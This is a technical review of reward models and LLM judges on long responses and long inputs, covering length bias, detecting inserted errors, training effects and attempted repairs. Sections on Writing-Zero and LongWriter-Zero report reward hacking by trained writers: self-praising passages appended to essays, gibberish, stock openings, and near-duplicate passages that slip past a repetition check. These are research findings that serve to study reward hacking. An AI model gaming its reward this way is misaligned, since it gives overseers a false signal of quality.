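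Subramanian measured a related bias on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents better and worse answers in different styles. On a sample of 1,350 pairs, judges were less accurate when the worse answer was the more detailed or heavily formatted one than when the better answer was. The gap ranged from 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning to 33.1 points for the decision model Clef-flash. The styles differ in formatting as well as detail, so the test doesn't measure length bias alone.

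These gaps compare the two extremes, so they are larger than the accuracy a judge loses relative to answers in the same style. Four decision models also judged the full set of 11,943 pairs:

| Decision model | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 87.6% | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| d1-ultra | 92.4% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| DReX-Max | 93.3% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
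| pplx-decider 1.2 | 90.1% | 83.7% | 73.1% |

The gaps are now 9 to 17 points, compared with 13 to 23 for the same models on the sample. The models' accuracy is 7 to 11 points lower when the wrong answer is elaborate than when the answers are in the same style. They are still far more accurate than guessing.

All the judges were instructed not to reward length or formatting for its own sake, but this didn't remove the bias. Comparing responses with a reference answer nearly eliminated it. When Jev 1.14 only had to decide whether each response's final answer agreed with the reference, its gap on the sample fell from 12.9 points to 0.1. Kev-4B's gap went from 26.0 points to 1.9 in the opposite direction. This suggests that judges rely on elaborate presentation mainly when they can't determine which answer is correct.

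Padding by itself has much less effect. Subramanian separately tested pairs with both the original worse answer and a lengthened version of it, and between 94% and 99% of pairwise verdicts stayed the same. A longer wrong answer therefore seems to mislead a judge mainly when the added text looks like useful detail.

None of these judges is a Bradley-Terry classifier, and Kev-4B's training data contained no human preferences. A judge can therefore favor elaborate answers without preference training or the Bradley-Terry loss.

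### When a longer response really is better

In long writing, length is often a fair sign of quality. A short report on the history of a port, for example, has probably left something out. In the four subsets of Long-form RewardBench that LLMs labelled, the chosen responses are 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones on average. In mathematics, where the labels come from checking the final answer, they are only 5% longer. Huang and colleagues argue that the difference in length needn't be a bias, since longer responses often contain more useful information. But the LLMs that made the labels may also have favoured length. One could measure how much this matters by scoring a baseline that always picks the longest of the four responses.

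A simple length penalty lowers scores for useful detail as well as padding. Suppose one report on the port covers six periods in 3,000 tokens, another covers three in 1,500, and a reward model gives one point per period. If the developer subtracts a point for every 500 tokens, both reports score zero, even though the first is more complete. The same penalty works well against a padded report that covers three periods in 3,000 tokens, which scores −3. Testing a reward model for length bias requires varying length while keeping coverage fixed.

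Researchers have tried several ways of separating the two:

- *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes two earlier methods. ODIN splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part when the reward guides training. Crome adds training examples that contrast real improvements with changes of style.
- *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) also splits the reward in two, and combines this with balanced sampling of pairs in which the chosen response is longer or shorter.
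- *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a finished Bradley-Terry model when it scores a response. The method covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

Fein and colleagues also correct a finished classifier, by changing the hidden state from which it computes the score. They average the hidden states for wordy correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. For a new response with hidden state h, they compute

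h_new = h − (p·h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and the classifier then scores h_new as usual. If some real quality lies along the same direction, the correction removes that too.

On mathematics problems with 64 candidate solutions each, the correction lowered the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct solutions among those selected rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method can therefore remove most of the remaining correlation with little loss of accuracy. This has not yet been shown for reports of several thousand tokens, where useful detail and padding are harder to separate. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended text.

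Correcting one bias can also introduce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The team surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend checking the responses that the corrected reward selects for other traits, such as confidence and flattery, because a lower correlation with length on a fixed benchmark doesn't show whether another bias has replaced it.

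### Finding one error in a long response

The inserted-error test in Long-form RewardBench pairs a response containing a false or harmful passage with a copy containing a harmless passage instead. The two are almost the same length, so the test largely avoids length bias. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful passages came from a prepared list. The test excludes mathematics prompts because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning that follows it.

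The responses range from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with one possible insertion point for an error per 1,000 tokens. Each of the 100 prompts therefore has 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 combinations of length and position. With two kinds of error, this makes 7,200 pairs, the total that Huang and colleagues report. This suggests that each pair contains only one error, so the error makes up a smaller share of longer responses.

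GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally became less accurate as responses got longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. Language models often show this pattern, known as "lost in the middle", when they retrieve a fact from a long input. The classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, lost less accuracy as responses got longer, but it was more accurate when the error was near the end.

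The results appear only as heat maps, so the size of these effects is unclear. But the classifier's accuracy fell less with length than GPT-4o's, which limits how much better it can be at catching errors near the end. Suppose it caught 95% of errors in the last 1,000 tokens and 75% of errors anywhere else. Its accuracy would be 95% on the shortest responses, where every error is in the last 1,000 tokens. On the longest, where only one in eight is, it would be (95 + 7 × 75) / 8 = 77.5%. A large advantage for the last 1,000 tokens would therefore cause accuracy to fall steeply with length, so the advantage is probably either modest or spread over a larger part of long responses.

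GPT-4o may also have had to process more text than the classifier. If it compared the two copies directly, as in the benchmark's selection mode, it had to process about 16,000 tokens at the longest setting. The classifier scores each copy separately, so it never processes much more than 8,000 tokens at once. Having GPT-4o score each copy separately would make the comparison fairer, but tied scores would then become a problem.

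### Why are errors near the end easier to catch?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to give the most weight to the later part of a sequence, because the two sequences in each training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only after it.

Prompts in the Skywork collection average 96 tokens and responses 527, so the part that differs within a pair starts about 15% of the way through a typical sequence. Training on such pairs could teach a model to ignore the opening, but is unlikely to teach it to neglect the first half of an 8,000-token response. With prompts this short, the explanation would work only if the training responses differed mainly in their later parts.

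*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. It reports that training reward models on only the first 40% or 50% of each response made almost no difference to test accuracy on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and that keeping only 10% to 30% lowered it slightly. The early parts of the responses evidently contain most of what a reward model needs to tell them apart. However, the experiment doesn't show which part a model relies on when it sees the whole response, so it doesn't rule out the explanation.

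Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, blames the causal attention used in most classifiers, which prevents a token from drawing on later ones. Zang trained a classifier on HH-RLHF, a set of short conversations, then masked progressively more of each test sequence, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of a sequence was masked, then dropped sharply. Zang concludes that the classifier pays too much attention to later tokens.

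But paired conversations in HH-RLHF usually share everything except the last reply. If that reply takes up the last fifth of the sequence, masking the first 80% removes only shared text, so a perfect judge might lose little accuracy too when the reply makes sense on its own. Causal attention also lets the last token, from which the classifier computes its score, attend to the first. The architecture may still matter, because after an early error the two copies continue with thousands of identical tokens, and the error's effect has to persist through all of them to change the final hidden state.

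Language models outside reward modelling also show an advantage for recent text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models usually recall facts near the end of a long natural text better than facts near the beginning, although it also reports a case of the reverse. The classifier may have inherited this tendency from the language model it is built on, so preference training need not be the cause.

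One could test this by training the same classifier on two sets of pairs, one in which the responses differ only in the first half and one in which they differ only in the second. If errors were easier to catch in whichever half differed during training, that would support Huang and colleagues' explanation. If errors near the end were easier to catch either way, the cause would more likely be the architecture or the underlying language model.

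### Accuracy on the longest documents

Inserted errors are local, but a long report can also fail because it is badly organised or barely answers the question. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues studied how length affects judgements of whole documents. They split the items in each of the six datasets into four equal groups by length, using the average length of the pair when two documents were compared. Four of the stronger LLM judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) then evaluated the documents without rubrics or reference answers.

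| Dataset | Median length (tokens) | Accuracy from the shortest group to the longest |
|---|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch (formatted reports) | 9,610 | generally falls |
| SurGE (scientific surveys) | 35,949 | generally falls |
| VerifyBench (worked answers) | 1,693 | generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench (plain-text reports) | 9,605 | highest around the second group |
| WritingPreferenceBench (creative texts) | 2,179 | no decline, and some judges improve |
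| MA (medical reviews) | 4,516 | no clear pattern |

The three declines are fairly consistent across the judges, so they are unlikely to be chance. They occur at very different lengths, so there is no common length at which judges start to fail. A typical answer in VerifyBench is about a twentieth as long as a typical survey, yet accuracy falls with length in both datasets. The two sets of research reports have almost identical median lengths but different accuracy trends.

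Even where accuracy falls as length increases, length may not be the cause. In VerifyBench, the judge decides whether a worked answer is correct, and harder problems tend to produce longer answers. A judge that can't solve the problem would do badly however long the answer was. In the other two datasets, two long documents may both be thorough and therefore closer in quality than two short ones.

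Judges may also lose accuracy on the surveys because some prompts exceed the model's context window, which Chen and colleagues count as a wrong answer. A judge ranks four surveys at once, and together they average about 115,000 tokens. However, Chen and colleagues found that prompts exceeded the window mostly when rubrics and references made them even longer, so this probably explains only a small part of the decline here, if any.

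The analysis is broadly consistent with GPT-4o's trouble with longer responses in the inserted-error test. But it includes no classifiers, so it doesn't show whether a Bradley-Terry model's accuracy would decline in the same way.

### Training on short and long responses

If Bradley-Terry models fail on long text because they learned from short text, training them on longer responses should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with 30,000 new preference pairs. They had a language model write an instruction that each existing text could answer, a technique called instruction back-translation. They generated and labelled responses the same way as for the benchmark, then divided the pairs into four groups by length. They fine-tuned classifiers and generative models on each group and tested them all on Long-form RewardBench.

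The classifiers were about equally accurate whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to be more accurate after training on longer responses. Among the generative models, those built on Qwen were also much more accurate than those built on Llama.

This is the most direct evidence on whether short training data make Bradley-Terry models fail on long responses, and it counts against the idea. It fits the earlier comparison across benchmarks, in which classifiers lost only 1.5 points on average between RewardBench 2 and Long-form RewardBench. Collecting longer responses is also not an obvious way to improve a classifier, since the longer groups didn't help.

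The difference between the two kinds of model may partly reflect how they process the test. In the writing subset, the classifier scores one response of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens at a time, while a generative model that selects among four candidates has to process about 9,000 tokens. If both were trained on pairs of 1,000-token responses, the classifier's input would be two to three times as long as a training response, and the generative model's would be more than four times as long as a training pair. Fine-tuned judges also often give invalid output when choosing among four responses, and training on longer text may reduce such failures without improving judgement.

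A shortcut could also explain why the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed with training length. A reward model could do fairly well on this benchmark just by recognising a stronger model's writing. If the new training pairs reward the same shortcut, a classifier could learn it from short examples and apply it to long ones. Running the same classifiers on the inserted-error test would help rule this out, because the two copies in that test share nearly all their text.

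The shortest group may not have been very short. Huang and colleagues removed all responses under 200 tokens when building the benchmark, and the training set came from the same procedure. The experiment therefore tests whether classifiers can generalize from moderately long responses to longer ones, not from replies of one or two sentences.

More importantly, it covers long responses, not long inputs. A classifier trained on short responses may recognise a well-written 3,000-token report because good writing looks similar at both lengths. Finding the notice period in a 60,000-token contract is a different skill, and short prompts give a model little chance to learn it. The long-input results of Tang and colleagues don't settle the question for Bradley-Terry models, because the judges they describe as lacking long-context training are generative. A matching experiment would train versions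 of the same classifier on the same questions and answers, with supporting documents of 500, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, and test each on 60,000-token contracts.

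## What happens when a short-context reward model guides training?

Few experiments have used a reward model built for short text to guide training on long material. In the one with long inputs, the trained models scored less than half a point below where they started, which could easily be chance. Experiments on long writing found larger effects, including a model that padded its answers with praise for those same answers and sometimes wrote gibberish. But those experiments changed several things at once. Accuracy on a benchmark is also a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training.

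### How training magnifies a rare error

Suppose one in 100 of a language model's essays ends with a paragraph praising the essay, and a reward model always scores such essays highest. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such essay, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But when the reward model picks the best of 64 essays, it picks one with the praise 47% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64 contains it (1 − 0.99^64).

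Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes how often the model writes such essays. Developers usually have it maximise

average reward − λ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the original language model, and λ sets the penalty for moving. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. If the praise adds 0.5 to the reward of otherwise equal essays and λ is 0.1, the odds of praise rise by a factor of e^5, or 148, and 60% of essays end with it. With λ at 0.05, more than 99% do. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it pushes in the same direction.

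### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training results

An accurate reward model can also make training too slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training depends on how far apart they are. They measure this spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt.

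Take a policy that answers "90 days" to the contract question half the time and "30 days" the other half. One reward model scores the answers 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are always right, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.16. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

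The second variance is 1,600 times the first, so the minimum training time is about 12 times longer with the first reward model. They also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate number for every possible response, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the general conclusion.

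This could matter for long inputs, where a reward model that barely uses the document may give both contract answers nearly the same score. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, reduce the problem of small gaps. GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges both small gaps and noise. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

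Benchmarks also test reward models on responses from other language models, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the policy's responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported in 2024 that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 does better for best-of-N selection. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87, though the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark's focus domain, which tests whether a response answers the question asked, was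 a weaker predictor, probably because none of the seven task sets requires that skill. The same kind of mismatch may make a short-context benchmark a poor predictor of selection on long documents.

The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine sets of tasks. The Tulu model scored 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but the better ones brought the model to about the level of the DPO version, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

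The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had some of the highest benchmark scores, but often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all. Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu policy both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues didn't test more distant pairs, such as a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy, because different tokenizers would have complicated the training. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained only on the Skywork data while the policy was trained on Tulu prompts. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all, which may explain these results.

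When a reward model is trained on 100-token questions and used on 60,000-token contracts, the two sets of prompts differ much more than the Skywork and Tulu prompts do. That is a reason to expect problems, but these experiments used short tasks and so didn't test for them. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results wouldn't show whether a policy improved at first and later learned to exploit the reward model.

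### Choosing training answers for long inputs

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test on long inputs. They took 4,000 prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and had a language model answer each one twice. A judge scored both answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the higher-scoring one. They did this once with a short-context judge and once with the same judge after long-context training, then tested both fine-tuned models on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks.

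| Answers chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.97 | 37.81 |
| Short-context judge | 34.56 | 37.54 |
| Same judge after long-context training | 35.90 | 38.01 |

The two language models lost 0.4 and 0.3 points with the short-context judges and gained 0.9 and 0.2 with the retrained ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that short-context reward models fail to provide effective supervision and that theirs does significantly better. The numbers are weak support for the second claim, especially for Qwen. Each score comes from one training run, with no estimate of how much it would vary across repeated runs. The order is the same for both language models, but that would happen by luck one time in six if all six orders were equally likely. Any real effect is small, and much of it comes from synthetic tasks, which account for 44% of the difference between the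 two judges for Llama and 79% for Qwen if all six categories count equally.

Choosing between two answers should have only small effects. Suppose the language model answers correctly half the time and its two attempts are independent. Both are right in 25% of cases and both are wrong in another 25%, so the judge's choice matters only in the remaining half. A perfect judge would raise the share of correct training answers from 50% to 75%. A judge with 60% accuracy would raise it to 55%, and one that guessed would leave it at 50%.

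The short-context judges may have been close to guessing. Llama's judge was Con-J-Qwen2-7B, whose accuracy on Long-RewardBench is between 0.8% and 19% at these lengths, mostly because it often fails to give a usable verdict. Qwen's was Qwen3-8B itself, with an accuracy of 23% to 45%. Tang and colleagues don't say how they chose an answer when a judge gave no usable score. A comparison with randomly chosen answers would show whether the short-context judges did harm or just had no effect.

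The fine-tuning settings also list a maximum of 65,536 tokens per example, about half the length of the longest prompts, so the software presumably shortened or dropped some of them. Both judges are generative, so the experiment provides no evidence about Bradley-Terry classifiers. Repeating it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is right on 72% of the Long-RewardBench pairs without any long-context training, would test whether such a classifier can choose training data.

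### Essays that explain how good they are

Reinforcement learning exposes a reward model's faults more than a single choice between two answers does. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-32B-Base to write, mostly in Chinese. One version was trained with a scalar reward model, and the other with a generative reward model that critiques two responses and then scores both.

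| | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on everyday writing pairs | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| Trained writer's score on in-house test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained writer's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Mean length of its responses | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of its self-explanations | 417 | 58 |

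The self-explanations are passages where the model justifies or praises what it has just written. If the response lengths include them, they make up 22% of the average response from the first writer and 4% from the second, and account for about three fifths of the difference in length. Jia and colleagues don't give a unit for the lengths, which could be tokens or Chinese characters, but the proportions don't depend on the unit.

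The scalar reward model was more accurate on every benchmark, but the writing model trained with it did much worse on the in-house test, and some of its output had turned into gibberish. That writing model still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by another language model, but Jia and colleagues discount this result because reward hacking probably inflated it.

It would be a mistake to blame the scalar score alone, because the two runs differed in several other ways:

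- The scalar model learned from about 200,000 preference pairs of all kinds, and the generative one from about 10,000 selected writing pairs.
- The first run used GRPO, which keeps differences in the size of the scores within a group. The second used a new algorithm that compares each response with a randomly chosen one from the same group and gives it +1 for a win and −1 otherwise.
- The generative model saw two responses together, while the scalar model scored them one at a time.

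The in-house test is also evidence against a general problem with scalar scores, because the grader that penalized the gibberish is itself a scalar reward model. Jia and colleagues trained it on human preferences about responses to the test prompts, and its scores agree closely with human judgements. Its training data covered the kind of material it had to grade, and the writing model hadn't been trained to maximize its scores.

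The choice of reward model mattered less when the researchers started from a model already fine-tuned on writing. The in-house scores were 3.69 with the scalar reward model and 3.93 with the generative one. When people compared outputs from the two trained models on 166 prompts, they preferred the one trained with the generative reward model on 28 and the other on 18, and had no preference on 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be chance. The severe failure may therefore require a weak starting model as well as a faulty reward, though one pair of runs can't establish that.

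### Separate scores for length and format

Developers can also keep a Bradley-Terry score and add other scores to limit its faults. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongWriter-Zero* to train Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. Their writing score comes from a Bradley-Terry model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human preferences about writing. This score covers qualities such as fluency and coherence, but not detailed factual accuracy.

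The second score measures whether the text is a suitable length. Another language model estimates a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range scores 1. A shorter text scores its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would score 0.5. A text above the range loses points gradually. Unlike a simple length penalty, this score doesn't drop when a report is as long as the user wanted.

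But a model can reach the right length by repeating itself. The third score therefore checks for repeated content, as well as for the required layout of a planning section followed by the answer. Wu and colleagues convert each score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the group, then take the mean:

combined advantage = (writing + length + format) / 3.

Standardizing the scores before averaging them stops the one with the widest range from dominating. If padding puts a report 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on writing, 1.0 below on length and 0.8 below on format, the average is −0.2, so training makes such reports less likely, whereas training on the writing score alone would make them more likely.

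In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, the finished model beat six strong models, with win rates of 62% to 98%. Human annotators also preferred its texts to those by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. These comparisons are better evidence than its WritingBench score of 8.69, because Jia and colleagues' writer scored 8.87 despite being prone to gibberish. A Bradley-Terry score can evidently contribute to successful training on very long responses. How much the length and format scores helped is unclear, because Wu and colleagues don't report a run without them. Extra pretraining on books and the planning step also improved the results.

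The extra scores didn't stop all the exploitation. The model learned stock openings such as "Early morning...", which earned higher writing scores, and inserted sophisticated-sounding words where they added nothing. It also repeated passages with small changes to get past the repetition check. Wu and colleagues had removed the KL penalty, so the reward didn't penalise the model for drifting from its original style.

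Training with a generative judge still requires such controls. Wei and colleagues (2026), a group that included researchers at Baidu, trained writing models with a judge that compares two texts. They added penalties for length and structure after finding that reinforcement learning tends to make long stories too short and short pieces too wordy. A text gets +2 if the judge prefers it to another from the same group and −2 if not, and the length penalty can reach 5. A winning story that is far too short therefore scores −3, which is lower than the −2 for a losing story of the right length.

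Their judge may also have had to score longer material than it was trained on. It was trained on the Reddit stories and greetings mentioned earlier, with a limit of 5,200 tokens processed at once. The writer models could produce up to 4,000 tokens per response, so two long stories together could exceed that limit. Training with this judge still raised the 8-billion-parameter writer model's WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and the smaller writer models improved too. Given how WritingBench scored gibberish, human comparisons would be needed to confirm the gain.

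## Which repairs have been tested, and what did they gain?

Researchers have tried to improve long-context judging by extending the judge's context window, training it on long examples, shortening its input, and supplying aids such as reference answers. The largest gains were for judges that had often failed to give a verdict, and on questions with a checkable answer. Tang and colleagues retrained two Bradley-Terry classifiers on long inputs, but the classifiers' accuracy on pairs rose by only 0.2 and 2.6 points.

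### Extending the context window

Most current language models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vectors by an angle that grows along the sequence. A model trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens has never processed the angles that occur at token 120,000. Position interpolation scales the positions down into the range used in training. With a factor of four, token 120,000 gets the angle that token 30,000 had before. YaRN, a widely used version, mainly rescales the parts that rotate slowly. It leaves the fast ones unchanged because they help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart.

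Tang and colleagues used YaRN to extend the judge Con-J-Qwen2-7B from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and separately fine-tuned it on long examples. Both methods made it somewhat more accurate on long inputs but significantly lowered its RewardBench score. At 128,000 tokens, the judges also showed a strong bias related to length. The paper reports these results only in a chart, and it describes YaRN as training-free in one place and as part of a training run in another.

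According to the appendix, the fine-tuning examples were truncated or padded with zeros to reach their target length. Neither method would teach a judge much about finding a clause in a contract, since zeros are easy to ignore and truncation can remove the clause. The experiment is therefore a weak test of long-context fine-tuning, and it covers only one generative judge.

### Teaching a judge to ignore padding

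The same paper proposes a method called LongRM, which builds better long examples. It relies on the fact that a strong model can judge an answer more reliably when it reads only the passages that matter:

1. Weaker language models answer questions about long documents, which gives a mix of good and bad responses.
2. A stronger model judges these responses from the key passages, the question and the correct answer.
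3. The researchers add the discarded text back until the example reaches the length they want, up to 128,000 tokens, and keep the verdict.
4. They fine-tune the judge on these examples, so that it learns to reach the short-context verdict from the long input.
5. A further round of training teaches the judge to prefer verdicts that match their explanations.

In the contract example, the strong model would compare "90 days" with "30 days" using only the page with the notice clause. The judge being trained would then have to reach the same verdict from all 60,000 tokens. The label would be wrong if the discarded text changed the answer, for instance if an amendment 40 pages later set the period to 30 days.

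For the last step, several strong reward models score each response separately and explain their scores. The majority preference becomes the label. An explanation that agrees with it becomes part of the "winning" judgement, and explanations from models that disagreed go into the "losing" ones. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β(a_win − a_lose) − γ),

where

- a_win is the log-probability that the judge gives to the winning judgement, divided by its length in tokens, so that long explanations aren't at a disadvantage;
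- a_lose is the same quantity averaged over the losing judgements, of which there are two per example;
- β sets how strongly a difference between them counts;
- γ is the margin by which the winning judgement has to lead.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, applied to the judge's own texts instead of to the responses. In the appendix, β is 2.5 and γ is 0.5. With those values, if a_win is −0.8 and a_lose is −1.1, the term in brackets is 0.25 and the loss is 0.58. The main text swaps the values of β and γ. The appendix is probably right, because under the main text's values each token of the winning judgement would have to be about 148 times as likely as a losing one just to reach the margin, compared with 1.2 times under the appendix's.

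The final round mixes about 6,300 new examples with 80,000 ordinary short preference pairs, which may explain why short-context accuracy mostly survived.

### How much of the gain was usable answers?

The next table shows results for four generative judges. The overall average is the paper's own figure and includes the ranking items. Pair accuracy is weighted by the number of pairs in each task and uses the same column correction as before.

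| Judge | Overall average, before and after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after fine-tuning | Pairs, after both rounds | RewardBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 → 43.7 | 38.4% | 54.8% | 59.1% | 84.4 → 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 → 43.9 | 41.5% | 54.3% | 60.6% | 81.5 → 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.0 → 40.5 | 46.3% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 70.6 → 73.1 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 → 37.8 | 56.7% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 82.1 → 82.4 |

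Overall averages rose by 5 to 16 points, and RewardBench scores held steady or improved for every model except Qwen3-8B. On pairwise comparisons, the trained judges do about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.5%), but none matches the Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier, which gets 71.9% without this training.

Much of the gain probably came from getting the judges to answer at all. The paper doesn't report how often they failed to answer, but its results by length allow a lower bound on this part of the gain. If a judge's verdicts before training were no worse than guesses, answering every pair would have raised its score to at least 50%. At 16,000 tokens, Con-J rose from 27.4% to 54.8%, so under that assumption usable answers explain at least 22.6 of the 27.4 points gained.

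When the six length groups are weighted equally, more usable answers account for at least 81% of Con-J's improvement, 52% of Qwen3-8B's and 29% of Llama's. The true shares are probably higher, because a judge that gives a usable answer is usually more accurate than guessing. Con-J already gave usable answers most of the time at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and training raised its accuracy at those lengths by only 0 and 0.4 points. For all four judges, at least two thirds of the gain on pairs came in the first round of training, which teaches the output format along with the task.

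Selene scored above 50% at every length beforehand, so we can't use this argument to derive a minimum for it. Its 6.3-point gain may reflect better judgement, though when the improvement is broken down by length, more than half comes from the 128,000-token group.

At 8,000 tokens, the four trained judges score only 52–55%. Three gained less than 4 points at that length and one lost 4.6, although Tang and colleagues report consistent improvements at all lengths.

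### The same training on classifiers

Classifiers have no answer format to repair, so they are a useful check on how much LongRM improves judgement itself. The researchers trained two classifiers on their long-context preference data with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

| Task | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, before | After | GRM-Llama3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 64.6% | 74.2% | 55.4% | 51.7% |
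| Summaries | 80.5% | 73.5% | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Learning from examples | 80.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| Safety | 59.3% | 52.1% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Citation | 69.0% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Code | 72.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | 83.3% | 78.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| **All pairs** | **71.9%** | **72.1%** | **56.2%** | **58.8%** |
| Overall average in the paper | 50.1 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 50.5 |

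With the method, accuracy fell on four of the seven pairwise tasks for Skywork and on five for GRM, although the paper states that the method consistently improves the classifiers across all tasks. Skywork got 721 pairs right, up from 719. Nearly all of its 2.3-point rise in the overall average came from the ranking items, where it remained below chance.

The Skywork classifier did improve on document questions, the closest match to the contract example, where it gained 23 correct verdicts out of 240. It may have become better at checking answers against documents and worse at judging summaries and safety. The training data could have contributed to the drop on summaries, because it has the judge evaluate a summary of one tagged passage in a long document, whereas a real summary has to cover the whole document. But GRM was trained on the same data and improved on summaries by 17.5 points,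 so this can't be the full explanation.

Tang and colleagues suggest that strong classifiers have little room to improve and that they may have used too little long-context data. The first explanation is unconvincing for a score of 72%, since GPT-5.6 later scored above 80% on a sample of the same benchmark. It is still unclear whether they used too little data. They also don't report RewardBench scores for the retrained classifiers, so we don't know whether retraining made them less accurate on short inputs.

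### Giving the judge less to read

Another approach keeps the long document out of the reward model's input. *S2L-RM*, a 2024 workshop paper, starts with a reference response to the question. A factual verifier compares each new response with the reference and keeps those that agree closely enough. A short-context reward model then scores the remaining responses, given only the question, the reference and the response. In the contract example, the verifier would reject "30 days", and the reward model would choose between two answers that both give "90 days". The quality of the reference limits the method, which can reject a response that is right about something the reference omits.

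Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, divided the judging itself into smaller tasks. An LLM, GLM-4, gives each response four scores from 0 to 10, and their average is the reward:

- *Helpfulness* and *logicality* depend mostly on the question and the response, so the judge doesn't read the document.
- For *faithfulness*, the judge splits the response into factual statements. Software retrieves the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens for each one, and the judge decides whether they support it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Two supported statements, one partly supported and one unsupported give a score of 10 × 2.5 / 4 = 6.25.
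- For *completeness*, the judge reads the document in chunks of 4,096 tokens, extracts whatever is relevant from each, and checks whether the response covers it.

On 464 human-labelled pairs of responses, LongReward's scores picked the preferred response 66.2% of the time. GLM-4 reached 57.1% when it read the whole document and both responses at once and chose directly. This was no better than a short-context reward model that never received the document, which reached 58.3%. Removing either the faithfulness or the completeness score lowered LongReward's accuracy to 57.8%, which suggests that its advantage came from checking the document in pieces.

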